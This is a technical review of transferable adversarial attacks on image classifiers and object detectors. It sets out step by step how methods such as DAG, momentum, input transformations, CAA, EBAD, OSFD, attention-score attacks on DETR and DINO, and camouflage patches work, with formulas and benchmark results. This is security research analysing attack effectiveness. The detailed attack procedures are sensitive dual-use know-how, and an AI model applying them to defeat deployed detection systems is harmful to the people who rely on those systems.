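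Alignment cannot fully explain transfer, because the cosine is the same in both directions while transfer rates can differ. In the PGD comparison from the 2020 DAmageNet paper, images made on VGG19 fooled DenseNet-121 87.1% of the time, but images made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG19 only 55.5% of the time. A difference in gradient size could account for some of this gap. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) compared gradients directly and also found that similarity was linked to transfer, though other factors seemed to contribute. The formula also describes only one small step from the clean image, and an attack of ten or 200 steps may end at a point where the two models' gradients agree much less.

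### Simpler surrogates

The loss of a complex model can vary sharply over short distances and have many local maxima. A gradient search climbs to the nearest maximum and stops there, and another model is unlikely to have a maximum in the same place. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with a sketch in which a perturbation from a complex surrogate fails even against the same classifier trained on different data, while one from a simpler surrogate with a smoother loss fools both simple and complex targets. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) likewise treats a model as less complex when its loss is smoother, meaning that the loss varies less and has fewer local optima within epsilon of the image.

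*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* offers a more direct test of whether local maxima hinder transfer. Its surrogates are deliberately undertrained, partly to give them a simpler loss. On these surrogates, a plain iterative attack transferred almost as well as one with momentum, a technique for getting past local maxima. This is the expected result if local maxima hinder transfer, because momentum has little to correct once they are removed.

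A surrogate can presumably be too simple to be useful. A model that has learned very little will not have gradients that resemble those of a good detector, so past some point, making the surrogate simpler reduces alignment.

### Shared features

Neither account explains why separately trained networks have aligned gradients. The usual answer is that they learn similar features. If wheels are a good sign of a car, most networks trained on street photographs will rely on wheels, and a perturbation that hides or imitates wheels will mislead most of those networks. Wang and colleagues argue that intermediate layers capture more of these common features than final outputs do, and that the key to transfer is attacking the important features that don't depend on the model.

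For detectors, the evidence comes mainly from comparing backbones. Xie and colleagues found that a perturbation could do more harm when transferred between a detector and a segmentation network with the same backbone than between networks that perform the same task with different backbones. Shared early processing explains this more easily than the outputs do, since the outputs of detectors and segmentation networks have little in common.

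But this evidence is indirect, because a shared architecture may itself give two networks similar gradients, whatever features they have learned. Attacks that target features also don't reliably transfer better. In the benchmark that accompanies the review, some far outperformed a simple momentum attack on the classifier's output, while others did worse.

### Dense Adversary Generation

In 2017, Xie and colleagues used Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) to attack both detectors and segmentation networks.

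1. Collect the target set, the pixels or proposals that the network has to classify. (These "targets" have nothing to do with the target model.) For segmentation the set contains every pixel, and for detection a selection of proposals.
2. Draw a random reassignment of the classes in which no class keeps its own label. All dogs in one image might become boats, and all cars chairs. Members of the set whose true label is "background" stay as they are.
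3. Run the network and keep only the members that it still labels correctly.
4. Compute the gradient that lowers the score of the correct label and raises the score of the assigned wrong one, summed over the members kept in step 3.
5. Scale this gradient so that its largest value is 0.5, add it to the image, and return to step 3.

The attack stops when no member still has its correct label, or after 200 rounds for segmentation and 150 for detection. Writing f(c, t) for the network's score for class c on member t before conversion to probabilities, l for the correct label and l′ for the wrong one, the loss to minimise is

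L = Σₜ [ f(l, t) − f(l′, t) ]

In round m, with the sum now running only over the members that are still correct, the update is

rₘ = Σₜ [ ∇f(l′, t) − ∇f(l, t) ],  r′ₘ = 0.5 · rₘ / ‖rₘ‖∞

and the finished perturbation is the sum of all the r′ₘ.

Unlike PGD, DAG keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's values instead of only their signs. The pixel value with the largest gradient moves by 0.5 per round, and one with a tenth of that gradient moves by 0.05. DAG also has no epsilon, but the number of rounds limits the perturbation indirectly. An attack on a Faster R-CNN with the small backbone ZFNet took 47 rounds on average, and 47 rounds can change a value by at most 23.5. The actual changes were usually far smaller. Across the eight networks tested, the root mean square change per pixel, with the three colours combined, was between 0.4 and 0.8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

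The perturbations reduced all eight networks on which Xie and colleagues computed them to an mIoU or mAP between 1.95% and 5.92%. Fewer than 1% of images still had correctly labelled targets when the attack reached its iteration limit. More training data did not protect the detectors. The ZFNet version trained only on the 2007 photographs dropped from 58.70% to 3.61% mAP, and the version trained on both the 2007 and 2012 photographs dropped from 61.07% to 1.95%.

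Shrinking the set saves computation and focuses each round on what the network still gets right, but it probably makes DAG's perturbations transfer less well. A pixel leaves the set as soon as the network mislabels it, even if the wrong label barely outscores the correct one, and another network with a slightly different decision boundary may still get that pixel right. According to Demontis and colleagues, researchers widely accept that examples transfer better when the surrogate misclassifies them with high confidence.

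#### Why detection needs more proposals

DAG computes its target set once, on the clean image, so it must account for the new proposals that a two-stage detector generates from the perturbed image.

Xie and colleagues raised the overlap threshold for non-maximum suppression from 0.70 to 0.90 for this purpose. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways from the other, have an IoU above 0.70 if the shift is less than about 18 pixels, and above 0.90 if it is less than about 5. At the lower threshold, non-maximum suppression deletes every such box within about 18 pixels of a higher-scoring neighbour, leaving roughly 300 widely spaced boxes. At the higher threshold, it deletes only near-duplicates, leaving about 3,000. Almost any box that the detector proposes later will then lie within a few pixels of one that DAG has attacked. Since neighbouring boxes contain nearly the same part of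 the image, an error on one tends to carry over to the next.

DAG keeps only the boxes that overlap a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and for which the detector's confidence in that object's class is above 0.1. The mAP after the attack fell steadily as the threshold rose, but the attack needed more rounds. The remedy works only for detectors that generate proposals, which is one reason researchers later looked for a more general approach.

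### Overfitting the surrogate

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares computing a perturbation to training a model, and trying the perturbation on an unseen network to testing that model on new data. This analogy, which underlies most of this later work, implies that a perturbation can overfit to quirks of the surrogate that no other network has.

In their review, Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 classifier with an epsilon of 16 and tested them on 12 other models, seven of them ordinary classifiers and five protected by defences. The table gives the share of 1,000 images that each model misclassified. The last column is calculated from their figures for the 12 models and excludes the ResNet-50 surrogate.

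| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Swin transformer | Mean of the 12 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM (ten steps) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM (adds momentum) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 33.1% |
| TIM (translation) | 97.8% | 57.9% | 19.0% | 33.9% |
| SIM (scale) | 100.0% | 70.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| DIM (resizing and padding) | 98.7% | 71.0% | 45.3% | 45.6% |
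| MEF (flat maxima) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 88.3% | 75.7% |
| OPS (many transformations) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 96.3% | 90.4% |

I-FGSM is the attack that DetecBench calls BIM. Going from one step to ten doubles the surrogate's error rate and lowers the error rates of the other models. These rates include mistakes the models would make without an attack. An adversarially trained classifier among the 12 misclassified about 40% of the images under each of the first three attacks, and most of those errors probably had little to do with the attack.

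#### Momentum

MI-FGSM averages the direction of travel over past steps:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,  xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹) )

The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier direction carries over to the next step. Parts of the gradient that flip between steps cancel, while a direction that persists builds up. This damps sudden changes in direction, which are often specific to the surrogate's loss, and can also carry the search past a small local maximum.

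#### Transformed inputs

DIM, TIM and SIM apply the idea of data augmentation, in which developers train a model on altered copies of each image so that it doesn't memorise details. Here the attacker looks for a perturbation that still works after the alteration:

maximise the average of L( T(x + δ), θ, y ) over transformations T

DIM randomly resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size at each step. TIM optimizes the perturbation to remain effective when the image shifts slightly. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, so TIM computes one gradient and blurs it with a Gaussian kernel, which gives nearly the same result. SIM averages the gradients from copies of the image with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4 and so on.

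In the review's figures, TIM barely improves on momentum overall. It does better than momentum against some defences (32.3% versus 13.3% on one that cleans images with a diffusion model) but worse on several ordinary networks. A test-set maker who judged TIM on ordinary networks alone would reject it, though they might have preferred it to the other methods if they had looked only at defences.

#### Flat maxima

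MEF and related attacks look for a perturbed image whose loss stays high when the image moves a little further. One of them, RAP, writes the goal as

maximise over x′ the minimum of L(x′ + n, θ, y) over all n with ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ

where x′ is the adversarial example and n a small extra disturbance. Another model's loss will have its peaks in slightly different places, and a broad plateau is more likely to overlap with them than a narrow spike. Choosing a smooth surrogate has a similar purpose, but here the attacker keeps the surrogate and looks for a smooth part of its loss.

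Zhang and colleagues argue that such a search, if it examines only a small neighbourhood, may settle on a small flat area surrounded by steep drops, which they call deceptive flatness. Their attack penalises the largest nearby fall in loss and the largest nearby gradient. To link flatness to transfer, they assume that success rates on different models follow the same order as the losses on those models. They support this assumption by testing perturbations from a single surrogate on seven other classifiers.

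The ranking in the table does not measure progress over time. Wang and colleagues found that several attacks transfer less well than VMI-FGSM, a refinement of momentum that was published before them. They attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers. Many of the stronger attacks also require more computation because they compute several gradients per step.

### Why techniques for classifiers may fail on detectors

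All the models in that benchmark are classifiers. Some of the techniques are also useful for detectors. For example, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) added momentum and DIM to every existing attack they compared in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*. But detectors differ from classifiers in ways that affect each family of techniques.

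The simplest difference is that resizing or shifting a photograph of a dog moves the dog's box but leaves its class label unchanged. An attack that raises a detector's training loss on transformed images therefore has to move the true boxes too. Otherwise, it will partly favor predicted boxes that are in the right place.

Nearly all classifiers use the same loss, cross-entropy, so an attacker can simply add up the losses of several classifiers. But a detector's loss has several terms, which vary between designs.

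Ding and colleagues point to a third difference, in the features each model uses. A classifier relies mainly on information from the whole image, while a detector depends on strong local responses where the objects are. FDA, a feature attack built for classifiers, weakens feature values above the average across channels and strengthens those below it. Ding and colleagues argue that this average is an imprecise dividing line when features can be negative, as in YOLOv3. FDA's results varied widely between detectors. In direct attacks, it reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to zero but left a Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone at 0.088.

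### Ensembles of surrogates

A perturbation that fools several models cannot depend on the quirks of just one of them. Two targeted attacks on detectors apply this idea. They try to make the detector give one object a particular wrong label, which is harder to transfer than an arbitrary error.

#### CAA: adding a plausible context

*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) builds on the observation that detectors use the rest of the scene to recognise an object. For example, a bird relabelled as a table is more plausible with a chair nearby. The paper's attack, CAA, therefore also creates "helper objects" by relabelling other objects in the scene or inserting phantom ones.

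CAA chooses the helpers' labels and places any phantom objects using a context graph built from a large photograph collection. For each pair of classes, the graph records how often they appear together, how far apart they are and how large they are relative to the image. CAA draws the helpers' labels at random, weighted by how often each class appears with the new label, and uses the average distances and sizes to place any phantom objects.

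The attack begins without helpers and adds one at a time. At each stage it computes a perturbation that lowers the joint loss

L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + α_N L_N

where each Lᵢ is the training loss of one surrogate for the desired false output, and the positive weights αᵢ sum to 1. The surrogates were Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. After each stage the attacker tries the image on the target and stops if it works, which takes at most six queries.

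Context seems to contribute less than expected. On PASCAL VOC images with an epsilon of 10, an attack without helpers succeeded against the surrogate Faster R-CNN on 40.0% of images. Helpers with random labels and positions raised this to 52.4%, and helpers chosen from the context graph raised it to 55.8%. For YOLOv3, the corresponding rates were 53.8%, 69.2% and 75.6%. Random helpers produced more than two thirds of the gain in both cases. Some of that gain may come from each added helper giving the attack another chance to succeed.

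#### EBAD: balancing the surrogates

The weights αᵢ matter a great deal. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) measured the losses of several detectors for the same false labels and found that YOLOv3's was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. With equal weights, the attack in practice targets only YOLOv3. At an epsilon of 10, it succeeded against YOLOv3 on 91.5% of images and against Faster R-CNN on 27.9%, although both were surrogates.

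Their method, EBAD, first sets each surrogate's weight in inverse proportion to its loss:

αᵢ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / (N · Lᵢ)

If the two losses are 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, and each surrogate contributes 30.5 to the total. Balancing the losses raised the success rate against Faster R-CNN to 71.1%, while the rate against YOLOv3 fell only to 85.7%. CAA had given Faster R-CNN four times the weight of YOLOv3, far too little to offset a 60-fold difference in loss. The segmentation surrogates all used cross-entropy and had similar losses, so balancing made less difference there.

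EBAD then adjusts the weights to suit a particular target. It looks for the weights that minimise

L_target( x*(α), y* )

where x*(α) is the image that the surrogates produce with weights α, and y* is the false output that the attacker wants. The search is simple. The attacker computes an image, tries it on the target, nudges one weight up or down, computes a new image, and keeps whichever weight gives the target the lowest loss. This needs between 5 and 20 queries, because the search covers a handful of weights rather than millions of pixels. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) had introduced the same kind of search for classifiers, without the balancing.

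With balancing alone, EBAD is an ordinary transfer attack, because the target plays no part in computing the perturbation. Once the attacker queries the target and tunes the ensemble weights to lower the target's loss, the image is partly fitted to that target. Winter and colleagues call this "grey-box" because the attacker still sees none of the target's own weights or gradients, but learns more from the loss value than from a list of labels. CAA uses the target's answers only to decide when to stop, so the attacker learns much less from them, though they still determine which image the attacker keeps.

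The attack is grey-box only for the model that the attacker queried. For any other model, it is a transfer attack, and the queried model effectively acts as another surrogate. If the makers of a fixed test set use EBAD with queries, they should list the queried model alongside the surrogates, because its score will be lower than if the images had been transferred to it without queries.

### Distorting the features of the backbone

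Ding and colleagues took a different route with OSFD, which needs only one surrogate and ignores its output. An attack on the output can overfit a detector's later stages, so OSFD attacks the features of the backbone, which detectors are more likely to have in common. (RAD, the attack behind the AOCO test set, also avoids the raw output, by attacking maps of the pixels that influence a detection.) OSFD maximises

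L = Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ ( Fᵢⱼ(T(x̃)) − k · Fᵢⱼ(x) )²

Here x is the clean image, x̃ the adversarial one, and Fᵢⱼ the j-th of the Nᵢ feature values at backbone stage i. T is a random transformation, and k is a constant that Ding and colleagues set to 3.

Suppose k = 3 and a feature on an object has the value 2. The loss compares the adversarial value with 3 × 2 = 6, so the squared difference starts at 16. Raising the adversarial value to 3 would reduce the squared difference to 9, while lowering it to 1 would increase it to 25. The attack maximizes this difference, so it suppresses the feature. Just beside the object, the clean value may be only 0.1, so the comparison value is 0.3. If T has rotated part of the object into that spot, the adversarial value there might be 1. This is already above the comparison value, so the attack raises it further. The attack therefore weakens responses on objects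 and strengthens them around the edges, which leads to missed objects and stray boxes nearby.

Without T, this second effect disappears because the object's features never appear outside its original position. OSFD's T rotates the image by up to 7 degrees around a point near the centre of an object or of the whole image, enlarges it by up to 10% depending on the object's size, and blurs it. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, removing all three steps raised the mean mAP of seven other detectors from 0.039 to 0.195. Rotation mattered most, and removing it alone raised the mean to 0.062.

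It is less clear that attacking features is generally better than attacking outputs. Ding and colleagues claim that it is, based on comparing TOG, which raises the detector's training loss, with NRDM, which is close to OSFD with k = 1. NRDM did transfer better from YOLOv3 and VFNet. But the two attacks did equally well from Mask R-CNN, with a mean mAP of 0.123 on the other detectors, and TOG did slightly better from Faster R-CNN (0.130, against 0.147 for NRDM). OSFD beat both from all four surrogates, so its advantage seems to come from the direction in which it pushes the features, not merely from attacking them.

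## How far attacks transfer between object detectors

In 2017, a perturbation computed on one detector usually removed less than 10% of the mAP of a detector with a different design. By 2026, one attack removed more than 80% of the mAP of five out of six unseen detectors. The sixth, DINO, kept most of its mAP, and the reason is still unclear.

### Early results

Xie and colleagues computed DAG perturbations on four Faster R-CNN models and tested them on the same four models and on two R-FCN detectors, which have a different two-stage design. The table gives mAP in per cent on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. Models marked "07" were trained on VOC photographs from 2007, and those marked "07+12" on photographs from 2007 and 2012.

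| Perturbation from | ZFNet 07 | ZFNet 07+12 | VGG-16 07 | VGG-16 07+12 | R-FCN, ResNet-50 | R-FCN, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 76.40 | 78.06 |
| ZFNet 07 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 74.01 | 75.87 |
| ZFNet 07+12 | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 | 72.29 | 74.68 |
| VGG-16 07 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 72.84 | 74.79 |
| VGG-16 07+12 | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 | 70.55 | 72.78 |
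| Sum of both 07+12 rows | 13.15 | 2.13 | 28.92 | 4.28 | 63.93 | 67.25 |
| The same sum, shuffled | 58.51 | 61.09 | 68.68 | 71.78 | 76.23 | 77.71 |

Perturbations greatly reduced mAP when the surrogate and target had the same design and differed only in their training photographs. The 07 and 07+12 models share the 2007 photographs, so Xie and colleagues also tested two ZFNet models with no training photographs in common. The mAP fell from 56.03% to 25.40% in one direction and from 58.70% to 30.41% in the other, so this kind of transfer does not require shared images.

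A single perturbation lowered the target detector's score by only 3 to 8% of its clean value when the source detector had a different backbone or design. Chen and colleagues gave a roughly similar range, 5 to 10%, for early attacks on unseen detectors, including pairs that differed only in backbone.

Attacks made on the surrogate trained on more photographs transferred better to every other model in the table. Their perturbations were also about 13% larger, which may explain part of the advantage.

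Two perturbations added together lowered the score of the R-FCN with ResNet-50 by 12.5 points, while separately they lowered it by 4.1 and 5.9 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that perturbations from different networks are roughly orthogonal, so each keeps its effect in the sum. But the sum is also a larger perturbation. DAG's perturbations are tiny because it stops as soon as the surrogate fails, so its weak transfer is partly a result of this stopping rule.

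Transfer also depends on the attacker's objective. *TransRPN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021) attacked the region proposal network of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone, using an epsilon of 15, and tested the resulting images on nine detectors. Lowering the proposal network's objectness scores reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 from 0.58 to 0.36, while distorting its intermediate features reduced it to 0.02. For a YOLOv3 model with a small MobileNet backbone, mAP fell from 0.40 to 0.34 when the attack lowered objectness scores and to 0.05 when it distorted features. Random noise within the same epsilon limit left the two detectors at 0.55 and 0.38.

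This is better evidence for attacking features than Ding and colleagues' comparison of TOG and NRDM, because the surrogate, budget and optimiser stayed the same. Random resizing and padding improves transfer between classifiers, but it weakened the feature attack here. The mAP of the Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 fell only to 0.11 with it, compared with 0.02 without it.

A shared backbone did not guarantee transfer. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, DAG lowered the score of a Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 from 0.70 to 0.05, but it lowered the score of SSD300, a one-stage detector with the same backbone, only from 0.68 to 0.64. Their own feature attack on a ResNet-50 proposal network lowered the score of an SSD model with ResNet-50 (0.42 to 0.31) less than that of one with VGG-16 (0.41 to 0.21).

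In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) tested far more pairs, all within the YOLO family. They trained six YOLO architectures on every combination of three ship datasets, which gave 42 models, and attacked each model with TOG perturbations generated from all 42. YOLOv3-tiny, a cut-down YOLOv3, was the least effective surrogate overall, which suggests that simplicity alone does not make a small model a good surrogate.

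Manasut and colleagues also report that the surrogate's architecture made a significant difference when the surrogate and the target shared training data, but not when they shared none. They may have swapped the two groups. They list 1,332 attacks without shared data and 432 with it, but only 12 of the 49 ordered pairs of training sets have no dataset in common. With 36 pairs of architectures for each, that makes 432 attacks without shared data.

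### Seven detectors under the same attacks

These experiments used different datasets, budgets and targets, so their figures don't show how well attacks transfer in general. In February 2026, Winter and colleagues published a benchmark that tests recent attacks on the same seven detectors. All seven were trained on COCO and tested on the VOC2007 test images, whose 20 classes all occur in COCO. A prediction needed an IoU above 0.5 to count as correct.

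The benchmark covers four attacks:

- CAA computes its perturbations on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together.
- EBAD uses the same two surrogates and adjusts their weights by querying one of them.
- OSFD uses a single surrogate, which was YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN or Mask R-CNN.
- PhantomSponges adds one fixed perturbation to every image, to create false boxes that overload non-maximum suppression. Winter and colleagues computed it on YOLOv3 with separate VOC photographs.

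The table gives each detector's clean mAP in per cent, then the share of that mAP each attack removed. An asterisk marks a target that was also a surrogate.

| Target and backbone | Clean mAP | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30, YOLOv3 queried | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | Phantom-Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1* | 74.5* | 91.3* | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0* |
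| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7* | 72.5* | 90.7 | 95.7* | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4* | 10.9 |
| YOLOX, CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

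OSFD attacks generated on YOLOv3 lowered the mAP of FCOS from 78.9% to about 6% and of YOLOX from 87.5% to about 14%, but that of DINO only from 89.6% to about 65%. FCOS lost slightly more mAP than YOLOv3 itself. CAA and EBAD transferred much less. With an epsilon of 10, CAA lowered the mAP of the unseen detectors by between 0.7% (DINO) and 23.9% (DETR). EBAD was slightly weaker on every target when it queried Faster R-CNN instead of YOLOv3.

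OSFD outperformed CAA and EBAD while changing the images less. At an epsilon of 30, its perturbations generated on YOLOv3 had an average ℓ₂ norm of 8,256, compared with 9,464 for CAA and 12,339 for EBAD. They were also less visible, with an LPIPS of 0.20, compared with 0.31 and 0.40. However, OSFD has an easier goal, because it only has to cause some error, while the other two must produce a chosen wrong label.

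Resizing must account for part of the change measured in OSFD's images. OSFD resizes each image, and Winter and colleagues resized it back before measuring the ℓ₂ norm. At the attack's own resolution, no value changed by more than 7. On a photograph of 500 by 500 pixels, the largest size in VOC, changing every value by 7 gives a norm of only 6,062, so the attack cannot account for anything above that. Resizing probably lowers mAP only slightly, since detectors resize their inputs anyway, but the benchmark has no results for images that were only resized or given random noise.

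The backbone seems to matter more than the family of detector. OSFD attacks made on Faster R-CNN reduced the performance of FCOS and DETR, which also have a ResNet-50 backbone, by 96.7% and 93.4%. FCOS is a one-stage detector and DETR is a transformer, so neither has much in common with Faster R-CNN beyond the backbone. The reductions were between 70% and 78% for YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN and YOLOX, which have other backbones. This pattern is unsurprising because OSFD distorts backbone features. Li and colleagues' result for SSD with ResNet-50 is a reason not to assume that the pattern holds for every attack.

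All seven detectors were trained on the same COCO photographs, so the benchmark cannot measure how well these attacks transfer to a detector trained on private data. On an older graphics card, OSFD took 44 seconds per image, EBAD took 17 and CAA took 84. At that rate, generating one OSFD version of the VOC2007 test set would take about 60 hours.

### Is DINO resistant because it is a transformer?

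Winter and colleagues' conclusion that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors is broader than their figures support. DETR, which has a transformer after its backbone, lost 89.5% of its mAP under the OSFD attack made on YOLOv3. The benchmark's Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is a transformer (Swin-T, the smallest Swin model), lost 85.5%. YOLOX, which is convolutional throughout, lost slightly less than either.

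The results for the other attacks show no consistent difference between transformers and convolutional networks either. CAA and EBAD did more harm to DETR than to FCOS, which has the same backbone but no transformer. They did less harm to YOLOX than to the Mask R-CNN with Swin-T. The benchmark shows that one particular model, DINO with a Swin-L backbone, resists these transferred attacks.

Even DINO's resistance is weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text gives 27.3% as DINO's largest loss, but OSFD caused a 40.2% loss when the surrogate was Mask R-CNN with Swin-T. Swin-T has a similar design to DINO's Swin-L backbone, which probably helped the attack transfer. None of the surrogates was as recent as DINO, because the code for most attacks depends on older software that doesn't include newer detectors.

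DINO with Swin-L differs from the other six detectors in several ways at once. It is a later relative of DETR that uses deformable attention, in which each position in the image draws on a few learned sampling points instead of every other position. It is also very large, with about 217 million parameters. Developers usually pre-train Swin-L on about 14 million photographs, compared with 1.3 million for Swin-T. DINO is also the most accurate of the seven on clean images. Among the five detectors that CAA never used as surrogates, losses to CAA fell almost steadily as clean accuracy rose.

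Testing the same perturbations on pairs of models that differ in only one respect would separate these causes. Many of these models already exist. For example, *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested DINO with six backbones, including ResNet-50, Swin-L and the convolutional network ConvNeXt.

| Models to compare | What the comparison would isolate |
|---|---|
| DINO with Swin-L, and DINO with ConvNeXt (217 and 219 million parameters) | A transformer backbone against a convolutional one of equal size |
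| Mask R-CNN with Swin-T, and with Swin-L, both pre-trained on the same photographs | The size of the backbone |
| DINO with Swin-L pre-trained on 1.3 million photographs, and on 14 million | The amount of pre-training |
| DINO with Swin-L, and Mask R-CNN with the same pre-trained Swin-L | The parts of the detector after the backbone |

If DINO with ConvNeXt resisted OSFD as well as DINO with Swin-L does, the transformer backbone could not be the cause of the resistance. These tests would also need surrogates with several kinds of backbone. Otherwise, a model might look resistant only because no surrogate resembled it.

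Jayasundara and colleagues collected figures from earlier work that confirm the pattern but don't show its cause. With an epsilon of 16 and 50 steps, DAG perturbations from a surrogate reduced mAP on COCO from 42.1 to 28.6 for DETR (a 32% relative loss) and from 56.8 to 50.7 for DINO with Swin-L (11%). GHFD, which attacks features, reduced the two models' mAP by 70% and 26%. DETR's 32% loss under DAG is also several times the loss DAG caused in unseen detectors in 2017, which is consistent with the original perturbations having been too small to transfer well.

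### Attacking the encoder's attention

DETR and DINO both have an encoder between the backbone and the stage that predicts boxes. The encoder uses attention to combine features from different parts of the image. In DETR, every position computes a score for every other position, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The position then receives an average of the other positions' features with those weights. If Q and K are two matrices computed from the features and d is the length of their rows, the scores Z and the weights A are

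Z = QKᵀ / √d,  A = softmax(Z)

In August 2026, Jayasundara and colleagues introduced an attack that aims at these scores and ignores the detector's output:

1. Run the detector on the clean image and find the positions inside boxes with a confidence above 0.5.
2. For each of these positions t, take its scores and write a corrupted version, Z*.
3. Use PGD to find a perturbation that brings the real scores as close as possible to the corrupted ones.

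With S positions in the image, the attacker minimises

(1/S) Σₛ ( Zₜₛ(x + δ) − Z*ₜₛ )²

averaged over the chosen positions and over the encoder's parallel sets of scores. Epsilon was 8, the step size 2 and the number of steps ten.

The researchers tried four kinds of corruption. "Dispersion" makes all the scores equal, so each object position attends equally to the whole image. "Re-ranking" reverses the order of the scores, and "permutation" shuffles them. "Peak-suppression" gives the highest score to the position that had the lowest and flattens the rest. The same method works on DINO, where the attacker instead corrupts the weights on the few sampling points.

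All four versions reduced the mAP of DETR with ResNet-50 on COCO from 42.1 to below 3. Dispersion was the strongest, reducing it to 0.97, while random noise within the same budget left it at 39.9. DINO with Swin-L fell from 56.8 to between 1.44 and 9.22, compared with 56.2 under random noise. So DINO with Swin-L, which resisted transfer best in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, has little resistance to a direct attack, much like ResNet-152 in the earlier comparison of classifiers.

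Four very different corruptions all work, but this doesn't justify Jayasundara and colleagues' inference that the weakness lies in attention itself. The encoder computes its attention scores from the backbone's features, so a perturbation can only change the scores by changing the features first. Damaged features might ruin the detections even if the attention weights stayed the same. Combining attacked features with the clean image's attention weights would show how much of the damage each one causes.

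The attack also transfers between DETR and DINO. Perturbations made on DETR reduced DINO with ResNet-50 from 49.2 to 12.19, a loss of 75%. Perturbations made on DINO reduced DETR from 42.1 to 12.35, a loss of 71%. AFOG, an earlier attack on detection transformers, caused losses of 64% and 69% respectively, so the new attack is clearly better from DETR to DINO but only slightly better from DINO to DETR.

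This experiment comes closest so far to testing why DINO resisted the attacks in the benchmark. A transferred attack cut DINO's score by three quarters when it used a ResNet-50 backbone, so its design alone does not protect it. The Swin-L backbone, or its pre-training, is therefore a more likely source of the resistance. But DETR was a close surrogate in this experiment, with the same backbone and a similar encoder. Running the same perturbations on DINO with Swin-L would be a fairer test.

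How these perturbations would affect convolutional detectors is unknown. Jayasundara and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial examples transferred well between variants of DETR but much less well to Faster R-CNN. OSFD did transfer well in the opposite direction, and the version made on Faster R-CNN reduced DETR's performance by 93.4%. The difference may be due to the direction of transfer or just to the attack used.

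### Patches

Some recent papers report high transfer rates for patch attacks. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, September 2026) presents CamoShift, an attack on detectors that combine a visible image with an infrared one. CamoShift makes a patch that resembles rust or dried mud and estimates how it would look in infrared. The table gives success rates on DroneVehicle, a set of vehicles photographed from drones, for patches made on each of three detectors.

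| Tested on | Patch from COMO | Patch from C2Former | Patch from YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMO | 64.2% | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| C2Former | 87.0% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| YOLOv8 | 78.4% | 82.8% | 88.9% |

The choice of surrogate makes little difference to how well a patch works. A patch made on YOLOv8 works slightly better on C2Former than on YOLOv8, and COMO is the hardest detector to attack, even with patches made on COMO.

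But besides adding a patch, CamoShift moves the vehicle within the infrared image, by up to 12, 24 or 48 pixels in each direction depending on the vehicle's size, and fills in the gap. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the detector finds nothing at either position. Under the usual rule, which ignores the new position, the success rate of the COMO patch on YOLOv8 would be 93.7% instead of 78.4%. In a test on COMO, adding the shift raised the success rate from 44.2% to 60.2%. Moving the vehicle is likely to disturb any detector that relies on the two images lining up, so the similar success rates across detectors may be due more to the shift than to the patch.

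CDUPatch, an earlier attack that leaves the infrared vehicle in place, shows more clearly how a patch transfers. Zhu and colleagues made its patches on COMO and tested them on all three detectors. The patches appeared to transfer fully when measured by success rate, which was 54.5% on COMO, 51.6% on YOLOv8 and 56.6% on C2Former. Over the same images, however, COMO lost 52% of its mAP, YOLOv8 28% and C2Former 24%, so only about half of the effect transferred by that measure. Random patches succeeded in 3 to 5% of cases, so covering part of a vehicle explains little of either result.

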